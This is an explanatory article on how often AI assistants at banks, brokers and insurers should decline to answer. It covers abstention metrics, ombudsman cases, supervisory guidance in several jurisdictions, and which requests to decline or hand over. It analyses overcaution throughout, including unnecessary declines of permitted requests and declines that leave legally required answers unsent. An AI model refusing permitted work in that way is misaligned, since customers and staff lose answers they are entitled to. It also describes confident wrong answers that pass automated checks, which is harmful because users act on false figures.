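# How often a language model should decline to answer in regulated financial work

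## What declining means and how it is measured

Banks, brokers and insurers use large language models to answer questions from staff and customers, read company filings and sort cases. A model can write a fluent reply even when it lacks the facts, so firms want it to decline some requests, which means giving no substantive answer. Researchers also call this abstention. A model that never declines passes on all its errors, some of which breach rules, while one that declines too often leaves customers without answers and overloads the staff who take over.

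A bank customer with a mortgage of about £1.2 million and savings of about £900,000 plans to sell the house before the current interest-rate deal ends. A member of staff asks the bank's AI assistant what early repayment charge the customer will face. This is the fee a lender takes when a borrower clears a loan ahead of an agreed date. The correct charge is 1% of the loan at the start of the deal, or £11,925. If the assistant gives that figure, the customer can plan around it. If it applies the 1% to the balance on the day of repayment, it will wrongly say that the customer can reduce the charge to about £3,000 by paying in the savings first, and this answer will read as well as the right one. If it declines and passes the question to the mortgage team, the customer waits and a colleague spends time on it, but nobody acts on a false figure.

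Bank staff gave the wrong answer in a real case, without any model. According to *DRN-4676228*, a 2024 decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, the UK body that settles complaints against financial firms, a Barclays adviser told a customer that the charge would apply only to the balance outstanding at redemption. The customer took the deal in May 2022, sold the house that October and paid £11,925. The ombudsman ordered Barclays to refund the charge with 8% simple interest, recalculate the mortgage interest and pay £250 for distress. The written offer put the charge at 1% of the loan amount but did not specify whether that meant the loan at the start or at redemption. Barclays confirmed the adviser's version to the ombudsman service during the complaint and corrected itself later. An assistant with only that offer to read would have had no sound basis for either figure, so it should have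 declined.

### Declining, refusing, hedging and handing over

A model declines when its reply contains no substantive answer. It may state that it cannot answer, ask for a missing fact or pass the case to a person. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, sorts the reasons for it into three groups: nobody could answer the query as it stands, the model is unlikely to be right, or an answer would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy.

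Refusing a harmful request belongs to the last group and differs from declining for lack of knowledge. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, call the first safety refusal and the second epistemic abstention. A model that refuses to explain how to disguise the source of a deposit may know how to do it, while a model that declines the early repayment question lacks the evidence to answer. Better documents would let the model answer the repayment question but should not change the refusal. A firm that counts the two together cannot tell whether a rising total means more suspicious requests or worse documents.

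Hedging means giving an answer with a warning, such as "the charge is probably about £3,000, but please check the terms." Wen and colleagues treat some hedged replies as partial abstention and suggest scoring them with weights. In financial work it is safer to count a hedged figure as an answer and grade it right or wrong, because a busy colleague could still read it out to the customer. Otherwise a firm could lower its measured error rate by adding disclaimers to the same wrong figures.

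When a staff member asks about a customer's mortgage and the customer has two, the assistant may ask which one the question concerns. It has then declined for the moment, but may answer once the staff member names the mortgage. If it does, a firm that counts first replies will record a decline and a firm that counts finished requests will record an answer, so two firms with identical assistants can publish different decline rates.

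A handover passes the declined request to a named person or team. An assistant that only says it cannot help has also declined, but no one is then responsible for the request. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that once a second decision maker takes over, the output of the whole system is what matters. The person who takes over can also be wrong, as the Barclays adviser was, and error figures for the model alone don't include those mistakes.

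A system can decline to answer even when its model has given an answer. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined a system in which a language model judges whether evidence supports a claim, and traced 33 cases that ended without a verdict. The model had declined to decide in 15 of them, and a fixed rule had overridden its decision in the other 18. A bank's assistant may have a similar rule, such as one that blocks any figure without a citation. Retraining the model will do little about declines caused by the rule, so the log should record whether the model or the rule caused each one.

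### The measures, from 1,000 requests

Suppose a firm puts 1,000 permitted requests to its assistant and grades the first reply to each. It also grades the answers the assistant would have given to the requests it declined.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Answered, right | 784 |
| Answered, wrong | 16 |
| Declined, answer would have been right | 60 |
| Declined, answer would have been wrong | 140 |
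| Total | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of requests that the model answers, and the decline rate is one minus coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the requests that the model did answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, write these in terms of counts. With C right answers, E wrong answers and N requests:

- coverage = (C + E) / N = 800 / 1,000 = 80%, so the decline rate is 20%
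- selective risk = E / (C + E) = 16 / 800 = 2%

Errors per request come to 16 / 1,000, or 1.6%. This is close to the selective risk here, but the gap grows as coverage falls. Terven and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on trivia questions and trained a separate component to choose which of its answers to release. Compared with a filter on the model's own confidence, the component raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Errors per question, which equal coverage times selective risk, barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.5%. But the share of questions answered correctly rose from about 16% to 26%, an improvement that errors per question alone would not show. Selective risk can also mislead on its own, because a model could reach 0% by answering only ten easy requests out of 1,000. For a model that declines everything, selective risk is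 undefined because the formula divides by zero.

A confident error is a wrong answer that passes every check and reaches the user. If the firm's checks run before release, all 16 wrong answers in the table are confident errors. Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, measured how such errors get through, using 1,000 questions about the filings of large US companies. Automatic checks tested whether each reply cited a page the model had seen, quoted it word for word and gave a number that appeared in the quotation. When asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months, one model quoted the correct line but took the number from the wrong column. Its answer of −2,874 passed every check, although the correct answer was 3,145.

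Nandula counts these errors per 1,000 questions asked, and separately counts the figures a model invents when the pages do not contain the one requested. Both give the user a wrong number that looks sound, so a firm should add the two counts. Across ten models in the plain version of the test, the total is 1,017 (944 plus 73), or about one reply in ten.

An unnecessary decline is one where the model's answer would have been right and permitted. The table has 60 of these, which is 6% of all requests, 30% of the declines, and 7% of the 844 requests that the model would have answered correctly, so a published rate means little without its denominator. Wen and colleagues also list two measures of the declines. Abstention precision is the share of declines that were justified, here 140 / 200 or 70%. Abstention recall is the share of would-be errors that the model withheld, here 140 / 156 or about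 90%. Declining therefore prevented 140 of the 156 errors the assistant would have made by answering everything, but it also withheld 60 right answers. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what an error and a decline each cost the firm.

The 60 is the hardest number in the table to obtain. In Terven and colleagues' system, the model writes an answer and the selector then releases or withholds it, so a grader can check the withheld answers. Other models decide whether to answer before they write anything. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) studied models of that kind in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, and had to run each problem five more times to learn whether the model could have solved it.

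### Two models with the same decline rate

A second assistant with the same knowledge would also get 844 of the 1,000 requests right if it answered them all. It also declines 20% of the requests, but chooses which ones at random. On average, the two compare as follows.

| | Declines mostly the hard requests | Declines at random |
|---|---|---|
| Decline rate | 20% | 20% |
| Right answers given | 784 | 675 |
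| Wrong answers given | 16 | 125 |
| Selective risk | 2.0% | 15.6% |
| Unnecessary declines | 60 | 169 |

The random assistant sends as many cases to staff as the selective one, but its answers are no more reliable than if it had never declined. The selective assistant is close to the best possible result at this rate. There are only 156 wrong answers to withhold, so any model that declines 200 of these requests must decline at least 44 that it would have answered correctly.

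A model can decline at nearly the right rate but on the wrong questions. Yang and colleagues trained models to choose between solving a problem themselves and delegating it to a stronger system. One version of the small model Qwen3-4B, trained on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems. It could solve 81.8%, counting a problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. Yet only 79.0% of its choices were correct, compared with the 81.8% it would have scored by attempting every problem. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct choice, chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

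Choosing well which questions to decline usually depends on a confidence score, a number that should rise with an answer's chance of being right. The system answers when the score reaches a threshold and declines otherwise. Moving the threshold changes both coverage and selective risk, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. The selective assistant's risk falls from 15.6% at full coverage to 2% at 80% coverage, while the random assistant's risk stays at 15.6%.

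A confidence score can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding when to decline. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, stress that this differs from ranking right answers above wrong ones. An assistant that attached a confidence of 84.4% to every reply would be perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 requests, but no threshold could separate its 156 errors from its correct answers.

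### What is different about financial work

Section 97 of the UK's *Consumer Credit Act 1974* requires a lender under a regulated consumer credit agreement to tell a borrower who asks how much would clear the debt, and to show how it calculated that amount. The law prescribes the statement's form and deadline, and a lender that fails to comply cannot enforce the agreement until it does. Section 172 makes the statement binding on the lender, although a court may grant relief if the figure is wrong. If an assistant declines to produce the figure, the lender still has to supply it, so declining without passing the request on can put the lender in breach.

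Errors may also take months to surface. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5106745*, a lender told two landlords in a July 2023 letter that their early repayment charge would end on 1 February 2024. The correct year was 2025, and the dispute began in February 2024, after the landlords had committed to a sale. They received £100 and no refund, largely because the lender had given them the right date several other times. The outcome of such a dispute can depend on which records the firm kept. In *DRN-5294945*, the ombudsman listened to the call in which a Co-operative Bank agent had wrongly ruled out a charge, and concluded that the agent's answer had not entirely convinced the customer. When Barclays could not produce one of its recordings, the ombudsman relied on a broker's email instead.

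Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms Use of GenAI*, notes that the record-retention requirements of FINRA, which oversees US brokers, apply to chatbot outputs. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists logs of prompts and outputs and records of the model version used among the monitoring practices. A log of what users saw will help settle a complaint about a wrong answer, but to count unnecessary declines, a firm also needs the answers its system withheld.

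## What supervisors ask of a model that may decline

US federal bank supervisors have not set a figure for how often a language model should decline to answer. Their guidance on model risk management, which covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern the models they rely on, has excluded generative AI, including language models, since April 2026. A November 2026 document lists what bank examiners may consider when they review such systems, but it creates no duties for banks. Brokers, state-supervised lenders and firms in Singapore, the UK and the EU work from other texts, which differ in legal force.

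### The US guidance on model risk

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued SR 11-7, a letter on model risk management. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, adopted it in 2017. Large US banks worked from the letter until 17 April 2026, when the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2 and the OCC numbers Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's handbook booklet on the subject and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering.

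The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) is not binding, and the agencies write that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models.

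The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. An assistant that explains an early repayment charge in prose fits this definition poorly, and footnote 3 excludes generative AI from the guidance. It also excludes agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving", and in the same footnote they leave each bank to work out suitable controls for them using its own risk management and governance practices.

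Some parts of a single assistant can be in scope while others are not. Suppose a language model drafts an answer, a separately trained component estimates the chance that the draft is right, and a fixed rule blocks any figure without a citation. The language model is out of scope. The fixed rule is too, because the definition excludes deterministic software with no statistical theory behind it. But footnote 3 keeps non-generative AI models in scope, so the component that estimates the chance may well count as a model. The agencies do not discuss this case. A bank would do better to validate the three parts together than to argue over which are in scope, since all of them determine what reaches the user.

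In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments from banks and the public but imposes no requirements. News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no sign of the request, though the agencies may have issued it.

### Ideas that carry over to declining

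A bank can still draw on the guidance. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November document, notes that some model risk principles "may be instructive" for generative systems. Several of these principles apply directly to when a system should decline to answer.

Materiality determines how much scrutiny a model should get. Under SR 26-2, it depends on the model's exposure, meaning how much its output weighs in business decisions, and its purpose, meaning what the bank uses it for. A bank may do little more with an immaterial model than list it and monitor its performance and any changes that would make it material. Suppose a bank uses one assistant to tell staff about branch opening hours and to tell borrowers how much would clear a loan. If 16 of 800 answers are wrong, the selective risk is 2% for either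 use. Wrong opening hours cause a few wasted journeys, but the bank may have to honour or correct each wrong loan balance. It therefore needs a separate error ceiling for each use.

The way staff use a model also changes over time. Those who find an assistant reliable on internal policy may start asking it about customers' mortgages. The agencies advise further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, and warn that even a sound model can carry high risk if people misapply it. Testing a threshold for declining on policy questions provides no evidence that it works for mortgage questions, so the assistant should decline those until the bank has tested the new use.

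Validation, which generally comes before first use, examines whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are. If there is an urgent business need to start sooner, the agencies suggest telling those affected about the model's limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Setting a high decline rate is one way to restrict use. A bank could release an assistant that answers only the questions with the clearest supporting documents, grade the answers it would have given to the rest, and let it answer more questions as the results come in.

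The agencies also want "effective challenge", which they describe as critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the standing to bring about changes. When a bank sets a threshold, the business team will usually notice the drawbacks of declines first, because declines lengthen its queues. A reviewer who can comment on the threshold but cannot get it raised lacks the standing the agencies describe.

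Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. For a credit model, the bank checks predicted defaults against real ones. When the model declines a request, the bank has no released answer to check, so the analysis should also cover a sample of withheld answers. Otherwise the bank could raise the threshold for answering and record a lower error rate without noticing the correct answers it had withheld.

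The agencies say in SR 26-2 that a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model if outcomes analysis finds material errors, or persistent deviations outside the bank's "established performance thresholds". This is the closest SR 26-2 comes to a limit on errors, and the bank sets the thresholds.

Monitoring continues after release to detect changes in products, customers, data and markets that could weaken a model. An unchanged decline rate can be a warning. Suppose a bank launches a mortgage with a new kind of repayment charge but does not add its terms to the assistant's documents. The assistant should decline more often as customers ask about the new mortgage. If the decline rate stays flat, the assistant may be answering those questions from the old product's terms.

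Most banks buy their language models, and a vendor may not disclose its code, data or methods. Under SR 26-2 the bank should still understand the product's design and performance, validate it internally or through an outside party, and keep checking that it remains accurate and fit for purpose. It should also document and justify any changes it makes to suit its own needs. Setting a confidence threshold is one such change. If the vendor updates the model, the same threshold may let through more errors or stop more good answers, so the bank should retest the threshold on the new version.

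A bank with several assistants also faces aggregate risk, which SR 26-2 describes as the effect of links between models and of shared data, assumptions or methods. Five assistants built on one vendor's model could all start to decline more often after the same update. Each team might have enough staff to handle its own increase, but if the same mortgage specialists take the handovers from all five, their queue would grow five times as fast as any one team expected.

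### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The OCC uses "superintelligence" for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the promise and potential of those technologies, and cites Executive Order 14434 for the change. The term therefore covers a chatbot that answers questions about bank charges, not only AI far beyond human ability.

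The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use and human review to cybersecurity and internal audit. Its main principle is that controls could grow stronger as the consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, by how much authority it gives the system and by the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff to draft. By the same reasoning, a bank should not relax its threshold merely because it has bought a more capable model, although it may do so if tests show fewer errors.

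Permitted use is the topic most closely related to what a model should decline. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may write down before release what a system is for, what it is not for, who may use it, which data and actions it can reach, and when a person should review its work or suspend it. The bank can use the excluded purposes as a list of requests to decline whatever the confidence score, since a system might be 99% accurate on a question it isn't permitted to answer.

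The framework distinguishes two forms of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system at work and has the authority and practical ability to step in. A bank can set the level of involvement according to the consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume of the use.

When an assistant hands its declined requests to staff, it has a human in the loop for those requests only. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, staff deal with 200, and the other 800 answers go out without prior approval, including all 16 wrong ones. If a bank described this arrangement to an examiner as "human in the loop", the description would fit only a fifth of the requests. To make it fit all of them, staff would also have to check the 800 drafts, which would remove much of the saving. The bank could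 instead require approval for the most consequential answers, such as loan balances, and monitor the others.

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 requests a month and gets 200 wrong, a selective risk of 2%. Five of those errors misstate the amount needed to pay off a loan. If those five become ten and everything else stays the same, serious errors double but selective risk rises only to 2.05%. The bank therefore needs to count serious errors separately, and it may need to decline questions that risk such errors more often than the average suggests.

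The framework ends with a method for sorting uses into risk tiers, which the OCC labels illustrative. To classify a use, a bank may weigh factors such as the importance of the decision, whether it can be reversed, its effect on customers and the sensitivity of the data. A bank could set a different error ceiling for each tier, but that would be the bank's own addition.

None of this binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. They also do not have to define a separate risk appetite for AI, which is a statement of how much AI risk the board will accept, although the framework mentions that a board may do so.

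By mid-2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination, according to Tolomia (2026), who cites a Reuters report. They asked about higher-risk uses such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening, largely to gather facts. They did not mandate particular practices, but their questions can still influence what banks do. A bank should expect examiners to ask why its assistant declines when it does, and should have test results to show them.

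### Brokers and state-supervised firms

FINRA's 2026 regulatory oversight report, published in December 2025, discusses generative AI but creates no new legal requirements. In it, FINRA reminds brokers that existing rules, including the duty to supervise staff and communications, apply whatever technology they use. FINRA also warns of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, such as misreadings of rules and wrong client or market data. The practices it lists include human review of outputs, regular checks for errors and bias, and the logs of prompts, outputs and model versions in Debevoise's summary.

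FINRA does not set a decline rate or a maximum error rate, and it does not require an assistant to pass every uncertain question to a person. A broker might reasonably conclude that its assistant should decline when it lacks the client data or the rule it needs to answer, but the broker could not cite FINRA to justify requiring a particular confidence score.

States supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published a framework of questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use for inspecting AI. According to the group's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the framework covers both state-chartered banks and state-licensed financial firms that are not banks. Those firms include lenders and payment companies that federal bank guidance does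 not cover.

PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the state framework covers generative AI, which SR 26-2 leaves out. The framework addressed these systems seven weeks before the OCC did. By November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) described AI oversight as part of routine state supervision, with expectations about how banks document their use of AI. Neither article mentions a decline rate or error ceiling. A state-chartered bank should still prepare a written explanation of its decline threshold, because examiners who work from lists of documents will probably ask for one.

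### Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026, effective 7 October 2027. Breaching MAS guidelines carries no penalty in itself, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's view of its risk. The November 2025 draft covered all financial institutions and included generative AI and agents. It proposed that firms keep an inventory of AI uses, rate each use by its impact, complexity and how far the firm relies on it, and match testing, human oversight and monitoring to the rating.

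The draft set no decline rate or error ceiling. A firm should rate its use of an assistant with the answered questions in mind, because the customer depends on each answer just as much however often the assistant declines. Firms may be tempted to argue from the draft's reliance measure that they rely less on an assistant that declines 40% of requests than on one that declines 10%, since it leaves more to people. That is true of the workload as a whole, but not of the questions the assistant answers.

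In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023. The statement took effect a year later and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that produces text, whereas the US definition requires quantitative estimates. The PRA expects banks to monitor a model's performance against thresholds they set, restrict its use where necessary and have a process for escalating exceptions. The statement as published does not set a standard rate at which a model should decline to answer.

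UK firms have questioned whether this kind of oversight can keep up. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) quotes the Bank of England's record of roundtables in February 2026, which says that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents multiply. Participants wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. The article also says that members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, are experimenting with AI that oversees other AI. Using a second model to decide whether to release the first one's answers would reduce handovers, but the firm would then have to show that the two models do not make the same mistakes.

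The EU's AI Act is law, unlike the guidance described so far. It classes systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, unless they do so to detect fraud, or if they assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An assistant that recommends a premium for a named applicant probably falls into these categories, but one that explains the wording of a policy does not do so merely because an insurer uses it.

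The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. RiskTemplate's *AI Risk & Governance*, a page from a seller of compliance templates, reports that EU negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to defer them to 2 December 2027. A firm should confirm in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, that the deferral became law before August. If the deferral did not, the duties already apply.

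The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and requires providers to state that level, with the measures used, in the instructions. It sets no numerical limit. The people who oversee a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output. If a firm has reason to think that using a system as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This duty to escalate concerns dangerous systems and does not require a system to pass each doubtful case to a person.

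### What a bank can infer about its decline rate

In these documents, "escalation" can mean either that a bank reports a fault in the system to managers or authorities, or that the system hands over one request to a member of staff. The table lists the two meanings separately.

| Document | Legal force | Decline rate or error ceiling | Escalating a fault | Handing over a doubtful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
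| SR 26-2 | Non-binding; excludes generative AI | None; bank sets its own performance thresholds | Procedures for responding to problems, as good practice | No duty |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Guide for examiners | None required | Suggested, in line with consequences | Bank may define when a person reviews |
| FINRA's 2026 report | No new requirements | None | Existing supervision rules apply | Human review listed as a practice |
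| State framework, 2026 | Resource for examiners | None reported | Not described in published accounts | Not described in published accounts |
| Singapore's guidelines | Guidelines, from October 2027 | None in the 2025 draft | Monitoring proposed in the draft | Oversight in proportion to risk |
| UK's SS1/23, as published | Supervisory expectations for some banks | None; bank sets its own thresholds | Expected | No general duty |
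| EU AI Act | Law, for high-risk uses | No figure; provider states accuracy | Required for certain risks | People must be able to override |

A bank can reasonably draw some working rules from the principles of materiality, validation and permitted use in these texts. The rules would make sense even without an examiner's request. The bank should list the requests its assistant is not allowed to answer and set a lower maximum error rate where mistakes do more harm. It should test the threshold for declining before release and again when the vendor changes the model. It should also record who chose the maximum error rate and on what evidence.

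Telling a board that SR 26-2 requires 98% accuracy, or that the OCC requires staff to check every answer below a given confidence score, would overstate what supervisors ask. The exclusion in footnote 3 removes only one piece of non-binding guidance. Consumer law, record-keeping rules and the general duty to operate safely still apply, so the footnote is not permission to run a language model without controls.

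The documents do not show that declining more always satisfies a supervisor. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations. Under the UK rule on figures for paying off a loan, a decline that nobody follows up can itself be a breach, and a compliance report that showed only falling errors would not show that breach.

### Room for judgement or a gap in the rules

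One argument for leaving generative AI out of SR 26-2 is that the older guidance suited it poorly. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, argues that rigidly applying the old framework to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment, and that the OCC was right to remove it. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter touch for low-risk uses. On this view, a bank should be free to let an assistant answer nearly every question about opening hours without the validation it would give a credit model.

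Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, says that examiners have tools they can use now, even though the federal guidance does not set rules for AI. If so, the exclusion leaves a smaller gap in supervision than it appears to.

Critics accept that the old framework was a poor fit but object that the agencies put nothing in its place. The American Banker article predicts that examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and monitors generative AI and who challenges the results. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although the agencies had issued it as guidance. Banks have reason to suspect that examiners may give a document more weight than its label suggests.

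Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still face the technology's risks, even though regulators may find definitive guidance impractical while it changes so fast. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

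The OCC's November framework addresses part of this criticism, because banks can now read the considerations that examiners may raise. It does not specify what response from a bank would be good enough. A bank with a 2% error ceiling for mortgage questions cannot know in advance whether its examiner will find that figure reasonable, and a cautious bank may set its model to decline far more often than its costs justify.

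The argument for judgement over a fixed rule is stronger for the decline rate itself. A rule that fixed the rate would have given the selective and random assistants the same result, although the random one was far less reliable. A single error ceiling for all uses would avoid that problem, but it would treat a wrong opening time as seriously as a wrong loan balance.

The critics make a stronger case about evidence. Supervisors have not said whether a bank should count first replies or finished requests, how many withheld answers it should grade, or which errors it should report separately from the average. They could settle these points without setting a decline rate, and the promised request for information would be a natural place to start.

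## Deciding which requests to decline, answer or hand over

Before a firm sets a confidence threshold, it should sort requests by why its assistant might decline them. There are four main reasons, and each calls for a different response:

- Missing evidence: the documents the assistant can read do not contain the answer, as with the Barclays mortgage offer. The assistant should pass such a question to someone who can find out.
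- Missing premise: the question leaves out a necessary fact or assumes something false. A customer may ask when "my fixed rate" ends but have no fixed-rate mortgage. The assistant should ask for the missing fact or correct the assumption.
- Low confidence: the question is complete and the documents contain the answer, but the model may still get it wrong, perhaps because it has to combine figures from several tables. The confidence threshold is for these requests.
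- Lack of authority: the assistant may not answer even if it would be right, usually because a rule restricts what the firm can tell the customer.

Suppose the 200 declines in the earlier example of 1,000 permitted requests consist of 90 for missing evidence, 50 for missing premises and 60 for low confidence. If the firm wants fewer declines, it can lower the confidence threshold for the 60 low-confidence requests. If it lowers the threshold for all 200, the assistant will also start guessing at the 90 answers that its documents do not contain. The firm can reduce those 90 declines only by adding the missing documents.

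The firm should apply a fixed rule to requests that the assistant has no authority to answer, whatever the confidence score, and count them separately. If customers send 50 such requests on top of the 1,000 and the firm includes them in its total, coverage falls from 80% to 76% even though the assistant has not changed.

A fixed rule works only if the system recognises the requests it covers, and customers phrase them in many ways. The firm should therefore check the draft reply as well as the question. It can also deny the assistant access to some records, so that a missed request does less harm.

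### Investment recommendations

A US broker that recommends a securities transaction or investment strategy to a retail customer must follow Regulation Best Interest, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule in force since June 2020. The broker has to weigh the risks, rewards and costs against the customer's circumstances, disclose key facts and deal with conflicts of interest. The rule allows recommendations, so a broker could in principle set up these steps for an assistant's recommendations, but the assistant has no authority to recommend anything until the broker has done so.

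The SEC decides whether a message is a "recommendation" by looking at the facts rather than applying a fixed definition. Those facts include whether the message amounts to a call to action and how closely it fits the individual customer. An assistant can state a fund's annual fee. If a customer asks which fund to buy for retirement and the assistant names one, that is probably a recommendation, in which case the broker has made it without the required steps. The law firm Covington notes that a chatbot's output may count as a broker's correspondence or as a retail communication, so the broker cannot treat it as informal chat.

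In the UK, most authorised firms move from guidance into regulated investment advice when they make a personal recommendation. A firm does this when it suggests that someone buy, sell or hold a particular investment, and either presents the suggestion as suitable for that person or bases it on their circumstances. Explaining how shares differ from bonds is guidance. Adding "this is not advice" to a personal recommendation is unlikely to turn it into guidance.

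The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, set April 2026 as the start date for a middle category called targeted support, which lets firms with the right permission make suggestions designed for groups of similar customers. An assistant at a firm without that permission should decline to make those suggestions too.

The rule has to account for the whole conversation. A customer may mention early on that she is 62 and retires in three years, then ask several messages later whether a particular bond fund is good. A favourable reply might count as general comment by itself, but after the earlier message she could reasonably read it as a suggestion for her.

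### Reports of suspicious activity

US banks file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, when they suspect money laundering or other crimes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a bank and its staff may not disclose a report or any information that would reveal that one exists. If anyone asks for a report, the bank must decline, cite this rule, and notify FinCEN of the request and its response.

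A bank may therefore have to act when a customer asks the assistant "Have you reported me?", even though the assistant declines to answer. *A Maybe Lesser Known SAR Requirement*, an article by the law firm Adams and Reese, explains that national banks must also tell the OCC about such requests, while state banks tell their own federal supervisor. The rule applies to a bank that receives a subpoena or is "otherwise requested" to disclose a report. That wording is broad, so the compliance team, rather than the assistant, should decide whether a chat message qualifies.

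The assistant should give the same reply when no report exists. FinCEN said in 2010 that banks should also keep confidential any document stating that they have not filed a report. Severson & Werson, another law firm, quotes the agency's reason, which is that a bank's failure to produce such a document would otherwise reveal that a report existed. If 1,000 customers ask, and the assistant truthfully tells 990 of them that there is no report but declines to answer the other ten, those ten will know that the bank has filed reports on them.

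Response times could reveal the same thing. If the assistant searches the reports before replying, or passes only some of these questions to staff, a customer may notice a longer wait. The simplest protection is to give the assistant no access to the reports and send every such question to the same team. The assistant can still show customers their own transactions, because the rule covers the report and not the underlying facts.

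### Reasons for refusing credit

An assistant can accidentally refuse a loan by predicting the lender's decision. In the 2011 edition of its commentary on Regulation B, which bars discrimination in lending, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives the example of a lender that tells a customer it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy. That lender has denied an application and must send the formal notice of refusal. An assistant that answers "Would I get a mortgage after my bankruptcy?" with a confident no may have done the same. It should explain how to apply and what the lender will consider, without predicting the result. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, so lenders should check that this example still applies.

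Once a lender has refused an application, the applicant is entitled to reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation, which requires specific reasons and treats a reference to the lender's "internal standards or policies" as insufficient. A cautious-sounding reply such as "you did not meet our lending criteria" would therefore break the rule. A detailed reply might also break it if the model reads the application and infers a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The model should repeat the reasons on record or pass the question to the lending team.

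If a lender gives its reasons orally, it must confirm them in writing within 30 days of receiving a written request from the applicant. If the applicant makes that request in a chat window and the assistant merely declines, the deadline still applies, and the lender may miss it without knowing it existed.

The CFPB withdrew two circulars on these notices in May 2025, including one on decisions by complex algorithms, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The duty to give specific reasons still applies because it comes from the regulation.

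### Requests that a firm may not leave unanswered

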